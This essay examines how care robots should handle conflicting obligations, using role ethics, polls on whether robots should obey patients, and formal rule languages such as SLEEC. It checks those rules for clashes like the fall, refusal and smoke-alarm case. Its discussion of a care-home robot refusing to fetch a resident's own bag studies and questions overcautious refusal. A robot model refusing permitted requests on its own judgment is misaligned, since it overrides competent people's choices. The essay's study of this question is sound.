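An agent with several roles can have conflicting obligations even if none of those obligations is intrinsic. In Margaret Edson's play *Wit*, Dr Kelekian is a cancer specialist, a medical researcher and a teacher of junior doctors, and these roles lead him to treat his patient, Vivian Bearing, in ways that seem morally questionable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that he could meet the obligations of all three roles.

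Machines can combine roles that people usually keep apart. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, point out that a single AI system can be an assistant, a companion and a fitness coach, and that users may not know which role's norms it will follow. They imagine a lonely, depressed person whose chatbot refuses to discuss personal matters. The refusal may be appropriate if the chatbot is a mathematics tutor, but not if it screens people for mental health problems. A care robot that keeps a patient company and also checks that they take their medicine could cause similar confusion. The patient might mention a skipped pill as if to a friend, and the robot would report it to the nurse.

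Earp and colleagues also describe relationships with AI as "layered", because a provider usually shapes what the system does. They compare this with parents who hire a nanny. The nanny has a commercial relationship with the parents and a caring relationship with the child, over whom she also has some authority. A robot that a family buys for an elderly parent is in a similar position, except that the patient is an adult and normally has the right to refuse what the family wants. Parents also care about their child for the child's own sake, while a company may not care about its users in that way. The company can also change the machine's behaviour remotely. After an update, the companion chatbot Replika stopped responding to sexual advances, and some users said the change had harmed them.

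A care robot may therefore have to deal with a patient, relatives, a physician, an owner and an institution, whose authority differs. A competent patient can refuse treatment. The physician directs the treatment but can usually only advise the patient about how to live. The owner decides what the robot is for, and the institution makes rules for everyone in the building. Relatives may have no authority unless the patient has given it to them or can no longer decide. The roboticists Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed that a robot "must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". This is sensible, but it does not determine what the robot should do when two people make conflicting requests that are each appropriate for their role.

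The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot ethics, polled people on whether ownership should influence a care robot's decisions. *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (Robohub, 2015), which announced the poll, explains that the patient, a hospital or a worried relative might have bought the robot. It also cites an earlier poll about self-driving cars, in which some people justified protecting the passengers by saying, "I bought the car. It should protect me."

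The poll had two cases. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic in poor health who cannot fetch things or cook for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her an alcoholic drink. Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. His doctor has advised a healthy diet to reduce the risk of another stroke, but he tells the robot to bring him junk food. People answered on a scale from "never" to "always", first supposing that the patient owned the robot and then that someone else did.

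Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results of a poll that received 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said that a robot owned by the patient should comply at least some of the time. Fewer than half said so when someone else owned the robot, and almost half of those who had said "always" for the patient's own robot switched to "never". But when the poll asked directly whether the decision should depend on who owned the robot, respondents were evenly divided.

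These answers can be consistent, because the half who thought ownership should matter could account for the whole shift. The figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, since anyone who came across the poll on a robotics website could take part. The same people also considered both kinds of owner, which may have encouraged them to treat the difference as important.

Some respondents said the robot should obey because people may do what they like with their property. This confuses property rights with Emma's right to decide whether to drink, which does not depend on who paid for the robot. Ownership does affect whether the robot has to help her. A hospital that lends out a robot may reasonably refuse to let it fetch whisky, just as a nurse might refuse. But Emma cannot fetch the drink herself, so if the robot is her only help, refusing comes close to making the decision for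 her. Other respondents put the patient's health first, and some suggested compromises. One wanted the robot to refuse once or twice and then obey, and another thought the patient and the doctor should go through the programming together. Joint programming is the better idea because Emma could decide while sober how she wants the robot to respond later. Earp and colleagues similarly suggest that competent users could choose to let an AI system override them in certain circumstances.

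In a care home, the institution's rules also apply. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical resident, Mohammed, who has respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum instead, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette.

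Paster and colleagues propose five steps for the robot to handle Mohammed's request. It starts with "global objectives" that stay constant, such as residents' health and safety, and then identifies Mohammed's immediate aim, which is to relax. Next it infers how he plans to do this and checks the plan against the global objectives. Finally, it looks for a way to resolve any conflict. Smoking could worsen his breathing, but a refusal could worsen his depression. The robot declines to fetch the bag and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. It would tell a visitor who made the same request only that smoking is not allowed.

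The robot's refusal is open to question. The home bans smoking, but Mohammed has asked for his own bag, not to smoke indoors. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag may contain a phone. The robot could bring it and remind him of the rule. They also acknowledge that their method assumes Mohammed shares the aim of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke. The health objective is intrinsic in the engineer's sense, because the designers built it in and it never changes. But the duty not to harm Mohammed does not clearly require anyone to keep his cigarettes from him, and his claim to make his own decisions also does not depend on the robot's role. Paster and colleagues say that their method gives no explicit guidance when several users have conflicting aims, so the robot would need another method if Mohammed's daughter told it to bring the bag and the nurse told it not to.

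People in clinical care also have conflicting roles. *Dual-Role Conflict* (Nortjé, Pontarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes Ms T, a woman in her late sixties with advanced lung cancer. She had appointed her daughter, a medical provider in another health system, to make medical decisions for her if she became unable to. After Ms T lost the capacity to decide, her daughter turned down palliative care, which she saw as giving up, and asked for full resuscitation if her mother's breathing failed. She then began to insist on particular doses and to refuse medicines she thought were wrong for her mother. The care team found the treatment difficult to manage and asked for an ethics consultation.

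Nortjé and colleagues think the problem arose when the daughter used her professional knowledge to undermine the team, which went beyond her role as decision-maker. They do not think having two roles was wrong in itself. As decision-maker, she had to choose what her mother would have chosen or, if she did not know that, what was best for her mother. Her wish to know that she had done everything for her mother came from a third role, as a daughter. They advise care teams to acknowledge a relative's several identities, compare the responsibilities of decision-maker and physician, and explain the limits of the decision-maker's authority.

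Explaining those limits would be useful with care robots too. If the daughter had bought her mother a robot, owning it would have given her no more authority over the doses. A provider can also take away one of a robot's roles, whereas the hospital could not ask the daughter to stop being a daughter. If companionship and monitoring conflict too often, the provider could assign them to separate machines.

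### Whether one kind always takes priority

One might settle conflicts between role-based and intrinsic obligations by always putting the intrinsic ones first. The best argument for this is that a role can create moral obligations only within limits that morality already sets. Taking a job as a gangster's enforcer, for example, does not give anyone a moral obligation to break people's legs. Moreau holds that an obligation is a moral one only if it is consistent with respecting everyone's life as equally valuable. If general morality determines which role-based obligations are real, it seems that it should also prevail when they conflict with intrinsic ones.

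A role-based obligation can be legitimate and still outweigh an intrinsic one. Suppose a lifeguard sees a man twist his ankle on the path behind the beach, and nobody else is near him. Anyone in that position has an obligation to help, but the lifeguard's obligation to watch the swimmers outweighs it. Many deontologists, who think that the rightness of an action depends on more than its results, take a similar view of promises. According to *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011), they hold that a person should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good. The duty not to harm people is plausibly harder to outweigh than the duty to help them, but a role-based obligation still seems able to outweigh it. For example, a police officer's duty to arrest a violent suspect can justify hurting the suspect a little.

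The opposite view is that role-based obligations always take precedence. The best support for it comes from the separatist thesis, which holds that the good professions do for society can justify their members in actions that would otherwise deserve reproach (discussed in Von Eschenbach, 2023, *Virtuous Leadership and The Separatist Thesis*). For example, lawyers keep terrible secrets because the legal system would work badly if clients could not confide in them. Someone could defend Rob's permission rule similarly, since people need to be able to rely on the robot.

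Now suppose the patient has a severe allergic reaction, an adrenaline injector is within Rob's reach, and the supervisor does not answer. The permission rule covers all medicines, but letting the patient die to follow it would be indefensible. A separatist can reply that a well-designed role would include an exception for emergencies. Designers should include one, but they would do so because the patient's life matters independently of the role, so the role would no longer decide the question by itself. Von Eschenbach also notes that the thesis does not give professionals absolute licence and covers only what they do to carry out their role. This limit would not prevent every abuse, since a carer who obeys a doctor's order to medicate a patient by force is also carrying out a role.

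Political leaders are a harder case. The American philosopher Michael Walzer thinks a leader's role requires doing what is best for the state, which may mean authorising torture to uncover a bomb plot. He thinks the leader ought to put the community first but still does something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it strange to describe this as a genuine dilemma and also say which option the leader should choose. Even if Walzer is right about the choice, the torture is still wrong despite the leader's role.

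The remaining view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia favours, is that neither role-based nor intrinsic obligations always take priority. The best argument for it is that both sides have convincing examples, such as the twisted ankle and the allergic reaction. Ross's account of prima facie duties also suggests this. But the view is false if it means that no particular obligations have a fixed order, because no job could make it right to kill a patient to free a bed. Designers can program the few fixed priorities directly. For everything else they need another method, such as an agent that weighs its assigned task against other duties.

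### Role ethics

Role ethics challenges the assumption, shared by these three views, that some obligations do not come from roles. In *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) compare Western and Confucian versions of role ethics and consider what they would mean for robots.

In Western philosophy, the Stoic Epictetus distinguished local roles, such as sibling or citizen, from the universal role everyone has as a rational being, which he valued more highly. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, thinks people can renounce a role that brings their duties into conflict, but not their identity as rational beings. Tim Dare objects that on such a view Kant's theory accounts for all of people's duties and the roles add nothing. He would make roles more fundamental. Christine Swanton replies that a role may be bad, so we need a standard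 outside it, which for her is virtue.

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont's Confucian version begins with the family. They describe a person as "the sum of the roles we live", such as daughter, older brother or friend, and others extend the idea to professional roles such as nurse. Good conduct is whatever helps people to grow in these relationships. It also involves feeling, so a nurse who only follows the rules is not truly caring. This standard would be difficult for Rob to meet if it has no feelings. The political philosopher Daniel Bell distinguishes a strong claim, that our roles determine the content of our moral obligations, from a weak one, that they only limit what we ought to do. Bell prefers the weak claim because a role's obligations change over time and roles can conflict, so people need moral standards from outside their roles. Peimin Ni defends Ames and Rosemont by arguing that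 roles are not fixed sets of rules and that people work out what is right within particular relationships. Kathleen Higgins worries that strong demands to conform to roles could oppress people who do not fit them.

If the strong claim is true, there are no intrinsic obligations in the sense used so far. An obligation to relieve a stranger's pain would have to come from some relationship, perhaps that of neighbour or host. Rob's two obligations would come from its roles as the supervisor's subordinate and the patient's carer. They would still conflict, so role ethics does not remove the dilemma, and it makes it harder to explain why the provider cannot cancel the patient's claim by redefining Rob's job. Epictetus can explain this better, because in his account the obligations that others call intrinsic belong to a role that nobody can give up. But that role belongs to rational beings, and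 it is doubtful whether Rob is one. Zhu and colleagues ask a related design question, which is whether every robot should have certain norms regardless of where it works.

Zhu and colleagues have proposed new basic relationships for robots, because the traditional Confucian ones, such as father and son or ruler and minister, fit machines badly and are sometimes sexist. Their list includes owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. But they conclude that a robot also needs more fundamental moral principles, which puts them closer to Bell than to Ames. For example, if a patient refuses medicine, a robot guided only by its role as caregiver cannot tell whether to put the patient's wellbeing or the patient's choice first. Wen, Han and Williams (2022) also combined roles with more conventional norms, in what they call the first computational method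 to centre relational roles in a robot's moral reasoning. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats how an agent could learn role obligations that suit its situation as an open question.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers could give a robot some obligations in advance and let it learn others. In their example, Tina buys a companion robot programmed with the general obligations of a companion. As it lives with her, it learns about her goals and habits, and some of the original obligations may change or disappear. This is reasonable for obligations that exist for Tina's benefit, such as reminding her about meals, if she turns out not to want the reminders. But it would be dangerous if the robot's obligation not to injure her visitors could change or disappear in the same way, because they have a claim to safety whatever the robot learns about Tina.

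## How conflicts arise from care situations and from a robot's rules

A care robot can usually meet its role-based and intrinsic obligations together. On most days the supervisor answers, so Rob can follow the permission rule and still keep the patient comfortable. When these obligations conflict, the cause may be the care situation, the wording of the rules, or both.

### Causes of conflict in care work

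A single act can fulfil one duty and breach another. A robot that helps people dress ought to protect their privacy, which normally means closing the curtains. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) considers a claustrophobic patient who insists on keeping the curtains open. Closing them would protect the patient's privacy but cause distress.

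Other conflicts come from a shortage of time or equipment. For example, two residents might fall at opposite ends of a corridor when the only robot on duty ought to go to both. Scheutz and Malle mention limited resources as one reason people fail to meet all their obligations, especially when they have to meet several goals in a short time. Duties may also seem compatible until a particular situation brings them into conflict. Joyce's master's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2020), describes a shop worker who must answer the phone immediately and must also serve at the till between ten and eleven. These duties conflict only if the phone rings while the worker is serving someone. A robot has the same problem if it must answer call bells and also stay beside a resident who might choke while eating.

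In Rob's case, a rule makes an action depend on a condition that Rob cannot satisfy. The failed connection removes the one way of meeting both obligations, though it doesn't create either of them. A consent requirement can have the same effect, because a robot that needs a person's agreement before it calls for help cannot get it from someone who is unconscious.

An order can also create a conflict when obeying and disobeying would both do harm. Suppose the patient has a burn and tells Rob to change the dressing. Changing it will hurt, and leaving it will lead to an infection. Scheutz and Malle derive the conflict as follows, where A is the action ordered:

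1. O(¬harm), the duty not to harm anybody
2. O(A), the duty to follow the order
3. □(A → harm), because A necessarily harms somebody
4. O(A) → O(harm), from 3 by inheritance
5. O(harm), from 2 and 4
6. O(harm) ∧ O(¬harm), from 1 and 5
7. O(harm ∧ ¬harm), from 6 by agglomeration

No robot can do what line 7 requires. Scheutz and Malle also assume that disobeying would necessarily harm the person who gave the order. The derivation never uses this assumption, but without it the robot could avoid harm by refusing. If doing A and not doing A both cause harm, the robot cannot meet a duty never to cause harm, even if no one has given it an order. The problem is therefore the first premise, which forbids harm of every kind and degree. A nurse's duty is closer to "do not cause harm without good reason", and changing a dressing that needs changing does not breach it.

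A resident may also withdraw consent during a task. Suppose a resident agrees to a bath, then tells the robot to stop halfway through. The robot ought to stop, but it also ought not to leave a wet and unsteady person alone in the tub. If the resident had refused before the bath began, the robot could have avoided the conflict by not starting. Starting a task can create new obligations that conflict with a later refusal.

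### Conflicts in the rules and conflicts in the facts

Some rules conflict whatever happens, and others conflict only in certain circumstances. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, make this distinction precise. They represent a robot's values as a set Ω of requirements on what happens over time, such as "never do anything dangerous". An action theory γ specifies what each of the robot's actions changes, and s₀ is the situation in which the robot starts. A plan π is a finite sequence of actions, and Sat(Ω, π, s₀, γ) is the set of values that the plan satisfies. The robot faces a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies them all:

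Sat(Ω, π, s₀, γ) ≠ Ω for every plan π.

Grandi and colleagues use "moral conflict" for any clash of this kind, even if some of the values aren't moral. They call the conflict physical if it arises from every possible starting situation, given what the robot's actions do, and logical if it arises from every starting situation under every possible action theory.

A robot that must keep a bedroom door open all night and keep it shut all night has a logical conflict. Changing the building or the robot would not help, so somebody has to rewrite the rules. A robot that must give a daily injection and must never cause even slight pain has a physical conflict if all its injections hurt. A painless injector would remove that conflict. Rob's conflict is neither logical nor physical, because Rob can obey both rules if the patient is comfortable or the supervisor answers.

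Grandi and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that delivers blood. Its aims are to arrive without delay, do nothing dangerous and annoy nobody. In an empty corridor it can meet all three. If people block its way, it can ask them to move, which takes time, or sound a horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. The conflict depends on the situation in the corridor, so someone who read only the list of aims would not see it.

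Two norms conflict if they evaluate behaviour inconsistently in a situation where both apply. Conflicts also differ in how far the two norms overlap, and in 1958 the legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross) set out three kinds on this basis. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) applies his classification to AI agents.

| Kind of conflict | How the behaviours are related | Example |
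|---|---|---|
| Direct | They are the same | "Give the painkiller" and "Do not give the painkiller" |
| Indirect | One is a special case of the other | "Give the painkiller" and "Give no medicine" |
| Intersecting | They overlap, but neither includes the other | "Relieve the pain" and "Give no medicine" |

Rob's case can be any of the three kinds of conflict, depending on how one describes the obligations. In Scheutz and Malle's formal version the conflict is direct, since the same act is both required and forbidden. If one instead describes the ban as the permission rule, which covers every medicine, the conflict is indirect. If Rob's other obligation is to relieve pain, the conflict is intersecting, because moving the patient may relieve pain without medicine, and many medicines do nothing for pain. The wording matters in practice because a robot obliged to relieve pain, unlike one obliged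 to give the drug, can try something that the ban does not cover.

Olson and colleagues' examples concern medical privacy. A woman named Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records, and later allows it to tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. These instructions conflict indirectly, because telling him is one way of sharing her records. Olson and colleagues point out that people can rarely list every exception in advance, so they keep adding instructions that contradict earlier ones. A care robot that takes a patient's instructions for years will accumulate many such conflicts, even if nobody made a mistake at the start.

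The classification does not cover every conflict in care work. For example, going to one fallen resident and going to another are separate acts that do not overlap, but they conflict when there is only one robot and the residents are far apart.

### Rules that a machine can check

Engineers can look for conflicts before a robot enters anyone's home if they write its obligations in a precise form. One such form is the SLEEC rule, which expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) developed a language for these rules with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and describe it in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. A basic rule has the form "when X then Y", where X is an event and Y is the robot's response. "Within" adds a deadline, "unless" introduces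 an exception, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the robot misses the deadline. Rules can also refer to measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any moment, such as the temperature or whether a person agrees to something.

Getir Yaman and colleagues require anyone who writes a rule forbidding a response to set a time limit on the ban, because it would otherwise be permanent.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the method with ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook a simple pasta dish, and it can call emergency support if the user falls or there is a fire. To write its rules, a team begins with a general principle such as autonomy. It then chooses a proxy, something the robot can detect that stands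 in for the principle. For autonomy, the proxy is the user's assent. Two of the resulting rules concern emergencies:

- R2: when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes.
- R3: if the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must instead refrain from calling for four minutes.

Each rule is reasonable. R2 protects everyone in the building, and R3 lets a person who has only slipped avoid an ambulance visit.

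### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Suppose the user falls and refuses the emergency call, and then the smoke alarm sounds. Whether the robot can obey both rules depends on the timing. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban in R3 as four minutes in their list of rules but as three in their discussion of the conflict. The calculation here uses four.

Let the fall happen at minute 0 and the alarm sound a minutes later. R3 forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. R2 requires one between minute a and minute a + 2. The robot cannot obey both if all the time it has for making the call lies within the ban, which is the case when

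a ≥ 0 and a + 2 ≤ 4, that is, when 0 ≤ a ≤ 2.

```
Minutes after the fall      0     1     2     3     4     5
R3 forbids a call           [=======================]
Alarm at 1: call due              [-----------]
Alarm at 3: call due                          [-----------]
```

If the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot must call by minute 3, but the ban lasts until minute 4, so the two rules conflict. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait for the ban to end and call before minute 5. An alarm at exactly minute 2 still produces a conflict, because Feng and colleagues define both periods to include their final moment.

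More generally, if the ban lasts b minutes and the smoke rule allows d minutes for the call, the robot cannot follow both rules when the alarm sounds less than b − d minutes after the fall. With a three-minute ban and a two-minute deadline, this happens only in the first minute. Calinescu and colleagues refer to an alarm within three minutes of the fall. The robot cannot call immediately during those three minutes, but if the alarm sounds after the first minute, it can still call before the deadline.

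The alarm may also sound a minute before the fall. If the robot calls immediately, there is no conflict. If it has not yet called when the user falls and refuses, it has one minute left to call but is not allowed to. This conflict is self-imposed, since a prompt call would have satisfied both rules.

Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the robot checks for an exception only when the rule is triggered. If a user refused help, then smelled smoke and changed her mind, the ban would still apply because the rule does not require the robot to check again. The designers could have the robot repeat the question, but they would have to anticipate the need for it.

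Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. This always leaves the robot time to call when the alarm follows the fall, but not always when the alarm comes first. If the alarm sounded between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called, even the shorter ban takes up all the time left to call.

### Finding conflicts before deployment

Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods for finding such conflicts automatically. One translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation for processes in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of a unit of time. A program called a model checker then searches for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose this notation partly because engineers can reuse it later to check whether a model of the robot follows the rules.

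The other method, which Feng and colleagues developed, checks all the rules at once. Their tool translates the rules into a form of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", and checks whether any course of events satisfies the resulting formulas. If none does, the tool produces a proof and uses it to highlight the clauses responsible. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper on the tool of that name, lists five problems the tool can look for: two kinds of conflict, rules that add nothing, rules that prevent the robot from doing its job, and rules that fail to prevent something bad.

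A rule is in vacuous conflict if triggering it always leads to a breach of some rule. A situational conflict arises only after a particular series of events, such as a fall followed by a refusal and an alarm. To find situational conflicts, the tool searches for cases in which bans cover all the time available for a required action, as in the calculation for ALMI.

Rob's obligations could be written in the same language:

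- when PatientInPain then GiveMedicine within 10 minutes
- when PatientInPain and not permission then not GiveMedicine within 10 minutes

The ban is in vacuous conflict, because whenever it applies, the rule about pain also applies and requires the opposite. The rule about pain is only in situational conflict, because Rob can obey it whenever it has permission. A checker could therefore alert the designers to the problem long before any connection failed, but it could not determine which rule should take priority.

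Feng and colleagues tested their tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI, a dressing robot and a drone that looks for tree diseases. Teams that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and several engineers wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because of that review. It did find 20 situational conflicts, three of them among ALMI's 39 rules. Each of the 20 involved two or three rules and a narrow set of circumstances, which helps explain why careful readers had missed them. The analysis took less than a minute for each system. Some of the study's co-authors wrote the rules, and others developed the tool.

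Finding conflicts is harder in general than these results may suggest. Grandi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a robot faces a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Feng and colleagues' tool is fast on small sets of rules, but it does not search for "transitive" situational conflicts, in which nothing blocks the required response at the moment the rule applies.

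### What the checks miss

Both methods cover only the events and measures that somebody has included. Suppose Rob's designers assume that the connection never fails and the supervisor always answers, so they leave out the possibility that Rob has no permission. The checker will then find no conflict.

ALMI's rules had a similar gap. R3's condition is that the person does not assent, which is true both of someone who refuses and of someone who is unconscious. If the user is unconscious, the original rule forbids calling for help for four minutes, and after that no rule about falls requires a call. Calinescu and colleagues show how a checker can expose this gap by comparing the rules with the robot's purpose, which includes calling for help when a person cannot respond. This works only if somebody has stated that purpose.

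The repair adds a check on whether the user is responsive and applies the ban only to responsive users who do not assent. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and watch for a reaction. This check can cause new errors. The robot may classify a deaf user who does not hear the question as unresponsive and call for help that the user would have refused. It may also classify a badly injured user who groans as responsive, and wait instead of calling for help.

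Checkers also cannot account for duties that nobody has written down. If the smoke alarm sounds three minutes after the fall, they report no conflict. Yet a robot that obeys both rules will wait a minute before calling, with a person on the floor and smoke in the house, because no rule requires it to call as soon as possible. Feng and colleagues' tool partly helps, because users can describe a bad outcome and check whether the robot could obey every rule and still let it happen. Their teams confirmed 38 such problems, with at least one in every system. But somebody has to think of the outcome first, and people may disagree about whether it is bad. The teams discussed, for instance, whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health.

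Rules that are compatible with one another may still conflict with how the robot does its ordinary work. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a design for ALMI that gives priority to finishing the current task. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients and agrees to a call for help, but the robot makes the call after five minutes, when the rule allows only four. Comparing the rules with one another would not reveal this delay, so engineers also have to check the design against the rules.

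### Preventing conflicts by design

For a care robot, the designers and the provider have to follow Marcus's principle of avoiding situations of conflict. Scheutz and Malle suggest making fewer commitments and allowing more time to fulfil them. A nursing home could, for example, avoid assigning the same robot to both call bells and mealtimes. However, Scheutz and Malle think such planning mainly helps with conflicts caused by limited resources. Human norms also conflict with one another, and individuals can do little about that.

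A backup connection would make Rob's predicament rarer but not impossible. Suppose the wireless connection fails one morning in a hundred, and so does a separate mobile connection. If the failures are independent, Rob loses both on one morning in ten thousand. In practice they may not be, since one power cut can disable both connections. A backup connection also doesn't help if the supervisor is asleep, so the provider needs a second person on call as well. If the supervisor instead gives approval the evening before, they have to decide without knowing the patient's condition in the morning.

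Another option is to give the robot a narrower role. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) discussed imagined situations with 38 intensive-care nurses in Istanbul. The nurses welcomed help with paperwork, transport and heavy physical work, but wanted robots to remain supervised and limited. One said a robot should not give medicine, although it might do so under supervision if the technology improved. Another would not let a robot enter a patient's room without a nurse.

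A robot that never handles medicine cannot face Rob's choice. But the nurses were mostly describing expectations, since about 92 per cent of them had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care. They also work in units where a nurse is normally close by. In a private home, a ban on handling medicine could leave the patient in pain with nobody there able to give the drug, and the provider would then have to send a person. A rule against entering rooms alone would also stop a robot from helping someone who falls at night.

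Changing the rules also has moral drawbacks. Shortening ALMI's ban from four minutes to one affects everyone who falls, including people whose homes are not on fire. If someone slips, feels fine and refuses a call, the shorter ban protects that refusal for only one minute, after which the robot may call but does not have to. One minute is the longest whole-minute ban that leaves time for a call whenever the alarm follows the fall, because a two-minute ban still conflicts with an alarm that sounds at the moment of the fall.

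The designers could instead have given the robot five minutes to respond to smoke, which would delay the call in every fire. Or they could let a smoke alarm cancel the refusal and keep the four minutes for ordinary falls. This seems the best of the three, because a fire also threatens the neighbours, and the user cannot refuse help on their behalf. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke rule priority once the robot is running. A checker can confirm that a proposed change removes the conflict, but choosing a change means deciding how much a person's refusal should count against the danger to that person and to others.

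Deleting a rule is the most drastic repair. In Feng and colleagues' study, about 60 per cent of the repairs added a rule and only 10 per cent removed one. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that ended in removal, involving a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. While the system is tracking the patient outdoors, the patient changes from full to partial consent. One rule now forbids outdoor tracking, but another requires the system to continue any tracking it has started. The tool reported a situational conflict.

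Two experts in software requirements and the system's engineer met to settle the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed that the system should anonymize the data and change how it transmits them, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

The remaining rules no longer conflict, but the sensors keep collecting data even though the patient asked for less tracking. Anonymity may protect the patient from exposure, but it does not give the patient control over what the system measures. A patient might have accepted this compromise or preferred to take the sensors off, but none of the three people who decided was a patient. Silva Junior and colleagues treat safety as non-negotiable but allow trade-offs with autonomy and privacy. Yet they trace the consent requirement to health-care and data-protection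 regulations, so a project team may not be entitled to waive it in a compromise. The team also accepted that the sensors could not be switched off, but a manufacturer could try to design sensors that stop safely when a patient withdraws consent.

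## How a robot can decide between conflicting obligations

Designers can often rewrite rules they know conflict, but some conflicts will remain, so the robot needs a way to choose between obligations. The simplest way is for people to rank its obligations in advance.

### Fixed rankings and exceptions

In a lexical order, the robot satisfies the highest-ranked obligation first and uses a lower one only to choose among options that do equally well on everything above it. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. In a paper on moral machines written with colleagues, Adam Poulsen recommends an order of this kind for care robots, with safety at the top. He describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed. If the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the controls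 and drives itself again.

A strict ranking of obligations suits the wheelchair, because a collision is usually worse than a moment's loss of independence. But once the higher obligation is at stake, even slightly, the lower one is ignored. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a car with a built-in breathalyser, and a drunk woman who needs the car to escape domestic violence. If the ban on drunk driving has absolute priority, the car will not start. If the car weighs the consequences instead, it may save her life, but she may kill two other people on the road. Poulsen replies that a breathalyser should be safe and should not reason about ethics. His answer protects other road users, but the woman still cannot use the car to escape.

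For Rob, a lexical order has the usual weakness of a fixed ranking, which is that it treats agony and a headache alike.

Exceptions to a rule can change which obligation comes first, depending on the circumstances. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that enforces SLEEC rules while a robot is working. The paper gives nine rules for a humanoid that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with their diet and exercise. Under one rule, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why the patient cannot eat yet. If the patient's blood sugar is low, the robot instead brings an approved snack and informs the nurse.

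The enforcement program is separate from the robot's ordinary controls, so people can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the software. The program turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", works out which clause applies, and sends the robot an instruction that overrides whatever it had planned.

A rule with two exceptions has the form "if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁, in which case O₁, unless C₂, in which case O₂". The program reads it as follows:

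- C₀ and not C₁: do O₀
- C₀ and C₁, but not C₂: do O₁
- C₀, C₁ and C₂: do O₂

Each exception is an exception to the one before it, so the order in which designers write them matters a great deal. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks the patient how to proceed, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. If a patient stops early because of a hurt knee, the robot will therefore offer encouragement before it alerts a nurse. If a patient hurts a knee but finishes every repetition, the robot will show the next exercise, because the first exception never applies. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they acknowledge that severe physical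 problems have to be handled outside these rules.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 randomly chosen combinations of conditions, which they fed to the program in place of real sensor readings. It selected the expected obligation every time. The whole process took 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104. The time for evaluating the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but for nine rules it was only a few milliseconds. They also ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, although that prototype could not yet handle time limits.

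The results show that the program follows its rules quickly and accurately, but they cannot show that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from those rules. For example, encouraging a patient with a hurt knee counts as a success in this test. The method also assumes that the rules are complete and free of conflicts. The four experts who reviewed them were all academics who had published on SLEEC rules.

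Rob's provider could write the permission rule in the same form:

```
IF the patient is in pain THEN give the painkiller
UNLESS there is no permission
    IN WHICH CASE call the supervisor
UNLESS nobody has answered for 15 minutes, the pain is severe
       and the drug is known to be safe
    IN WHICH CASE give one dose and report it
```

With this rule, Rob relieves the patient's pain after a quarter of an hour. But the rule works only because somebody anticipated that the line to the supervisor might be down on a night when the patient was in pain. If the drug might interact with another medicine, Rob keeps calling the supervisor, however small the risk and however bad the pain, until somebody adds another clause to the rule.

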